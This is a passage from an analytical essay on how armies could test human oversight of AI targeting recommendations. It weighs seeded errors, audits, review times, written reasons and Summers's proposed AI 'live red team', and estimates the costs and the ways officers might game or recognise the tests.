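Seeded errors could get people killed if armies put them in live queues. Nothing happens if an airport screener misses a fake bomb, because it exists only in an image, but a fake rocket launcher has coordinates, and somebody may fire at them if the safeguard that marks it as a test fails. A false target could also end up in another unit's intelligence database. Armies should therefore use seeded errors only in exercises, or in replays of old cases on a terminal with no link to weapons or live databases. The other checks don't involve false targets, so they don't carry this risk.

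Exercises, however, can reproduce the number of recommendations per hour in combat but not an officer's fear that a launcher will fire on their own unit. This makes any h measured with seeded errors less reliable. Review times from real operations can show how serious the problem is. If officers take 90 seconds per case in an exercise and 20 seconds in combat, the exercise result is probably too optimistic, and testers should repeat the exercise with 20 seconds per case. Audits, reasons, review times and strike outcomes avoid this problem because they all come from the operation itself. Recording a judgement first also works in combat, though headquarters staff would be tempted to suspend it on the busiest nights, when the results would matter most.

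Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 34% contained either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners may notice fewer flaws at work, because those in the study had first received an hour of instruction on them. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose.

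Even so, recognisable tests could seriously distort the results for targeting. Suppose officers recognise 34% of the seeded errors as tests and refuse them all, but catch only 40% of the rest. Their measured h is then 60%, but their h for real errors is 40%. With a veto rate of 7.8%, p is about 15%, not the 10% implied by the measured h, and officers are approving about 92 wrong targets per 1,000 instead of 40. Testers can reduce this problem by basing seeded errors on mistakes that audits have found in real cases.

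Audits of approvals are the hardest of these measures to game, because officers can't tell which approvals auditors will re-examine. Comparisons with strike outcomes are hard to game for the same reason. Review times and written reasons are easier to game. An officer who knows that inspectors check review times can leave a file open without reading it, and an officer who must give reasons can paste the same one into every form. Officers also know when they are recording a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, so they may take more care with those cases than with others.

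Secrecy hinders outside scrutiny more than it hinders the tests. An inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance could see the results of every check. Journalists and human rights groups can investigate only strike outcomes, and they usually can't tell whether software recommended the target. An army could publish its overall test results, as with campaign totals, without helping an enemy much.

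All this review takes time, and Santoro points out that hesitation costs more in a crisis. For a unit with 1,000 recommendations a month, the time needed might look like this:

| Check | Assumption | Staff time | Delays a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review times | Software records them | None | No |
| Seeded errors | 59 cases at 72 seconds | 1.2 hours, plus preparation | No, if outside live operations |
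| Judgement first | 46 cases at one extra minute | 0.8 hours | Slightly |
| Reasons | 1,000 cases at 15 seconds | 4.2 hours | Slightly |
| Audit | 278 cases at 15 minutes | 70 hours | No, if done afterwards |

The audit takes by far the most work, nearly two working weeks for one analyst, but it need not slow anyone down in a crisis. An audit done after a strike can't protect the people at that target, though it may protect those at the next one. Outcome comparisons don't delay strikes either, but the work they require varies too much to estimate, since one might need a drone flight and another a visit by investigators.

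### What research on testing oversight considers feasible

Civilian regulators have a similar problem, because the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems without saying how to test it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe options ranging from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has told the reviewer about automation bias. In an empirical test, staff oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect its errors and override the right outputs.

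Langer and colleagues consider checklists cheap but possibly ineffective. Empirical tests provide real evidence, but they need specialists in human behaviour, and the results may not apply elsewhere. How often to repeat them is also unclear, for example after every software update or change of staff. One solution Langer and colleagues suggest is to start with a checklist and add an empirical test if the results aren't clear enough. This seems too lenient for targeting, because a unit could tick every box and still approve 80 wrong targets in 1,000. A checklist is adequate for simple facts, such as whether officers can open the source video.

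Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations can always justify their approach in hindsight as the best possible one. An army should therefore decide what results would count as a pass before it runs the test.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a more detailed template, which records who monitors a system, what information they get and how they can intervene. It distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over time, and compliance with rules. In targeting, seeded errors would test real-time oversight, audits would support systemic oversight, and counts of required referrals would check compliance. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this paper exercise revealed a risk that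 responsibility would become diffuse between two overseers, but the researchers still list how to evaluate whether oversight is effective among the open questions.

Testing also has to consider how the work affects the people doing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops explored how people experienced the task, so they don't establish which approach catches more errors. Targeting officers also can't skip the easy cases, because the duty to verify applies to every attack. If officers receive too many recommendations to check properly, the unit should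 send each of them fewer.

### Summers's proposal

Summers (2026) would redesign the oversight as well as test it. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks on 5 October, argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of review and also use AI at full speed. Summers calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours would leave about 86 seconds for each decision, which assumes that one team makes every decision in turn. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have nearly 29 minutes per target, so the amount of review also depends on how many reviewers an army is willing to employ.

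Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human, before they fully integrate these systems. AI would then help with oversight. It could find relevant precedents, warn commanders about coalition partners' concerns, and act as a "live red team" that continuously challenges recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Summers accepts that people may defer to such a system and that it may narrow the options a commander sees, but treats these as problems for designers to solve. This approach would almost certainly require governments to trust the technology more than they are now comfortable doing.

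An army could test the red team by planting errors before trusting it. Suppose officers working alone refuse 60 of 100 wrong recommendations. The red team flags 70 of the 100, and officers refuse 56 of those. But they have come to assume that anything it doesn't flag is safe, so they refuse only six of the other 30. The total is 62, just two more than without the red team. If they had still refused 60% of the unflagged cases, they would have caught 18 of them, for a total of 74. Testers therefore need to measure the officers and the red team together.

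Summers also wants targeting systems to remain auditable, so that investigators can learn from mistakes. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. According to Oliverio, Joe Chapa told the September hearing that this kind of reconstruction can be difficult with complex AI. An auditor could establish that the truck was carrying drainpipes, but might not find out why the software classified it as a launcher. The developers would then struggle to prevent the same mistake.

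Some of the judgements Summers cares about most have no right answer to test against. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. Summers imagines an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. The commander is about to move to an unknown location. Officers could reasonably disagree about whether to strike, so this case can't serve as a seeded error. An army can still record who considered the ceasefire, what they knew about it and why they decided as they did.
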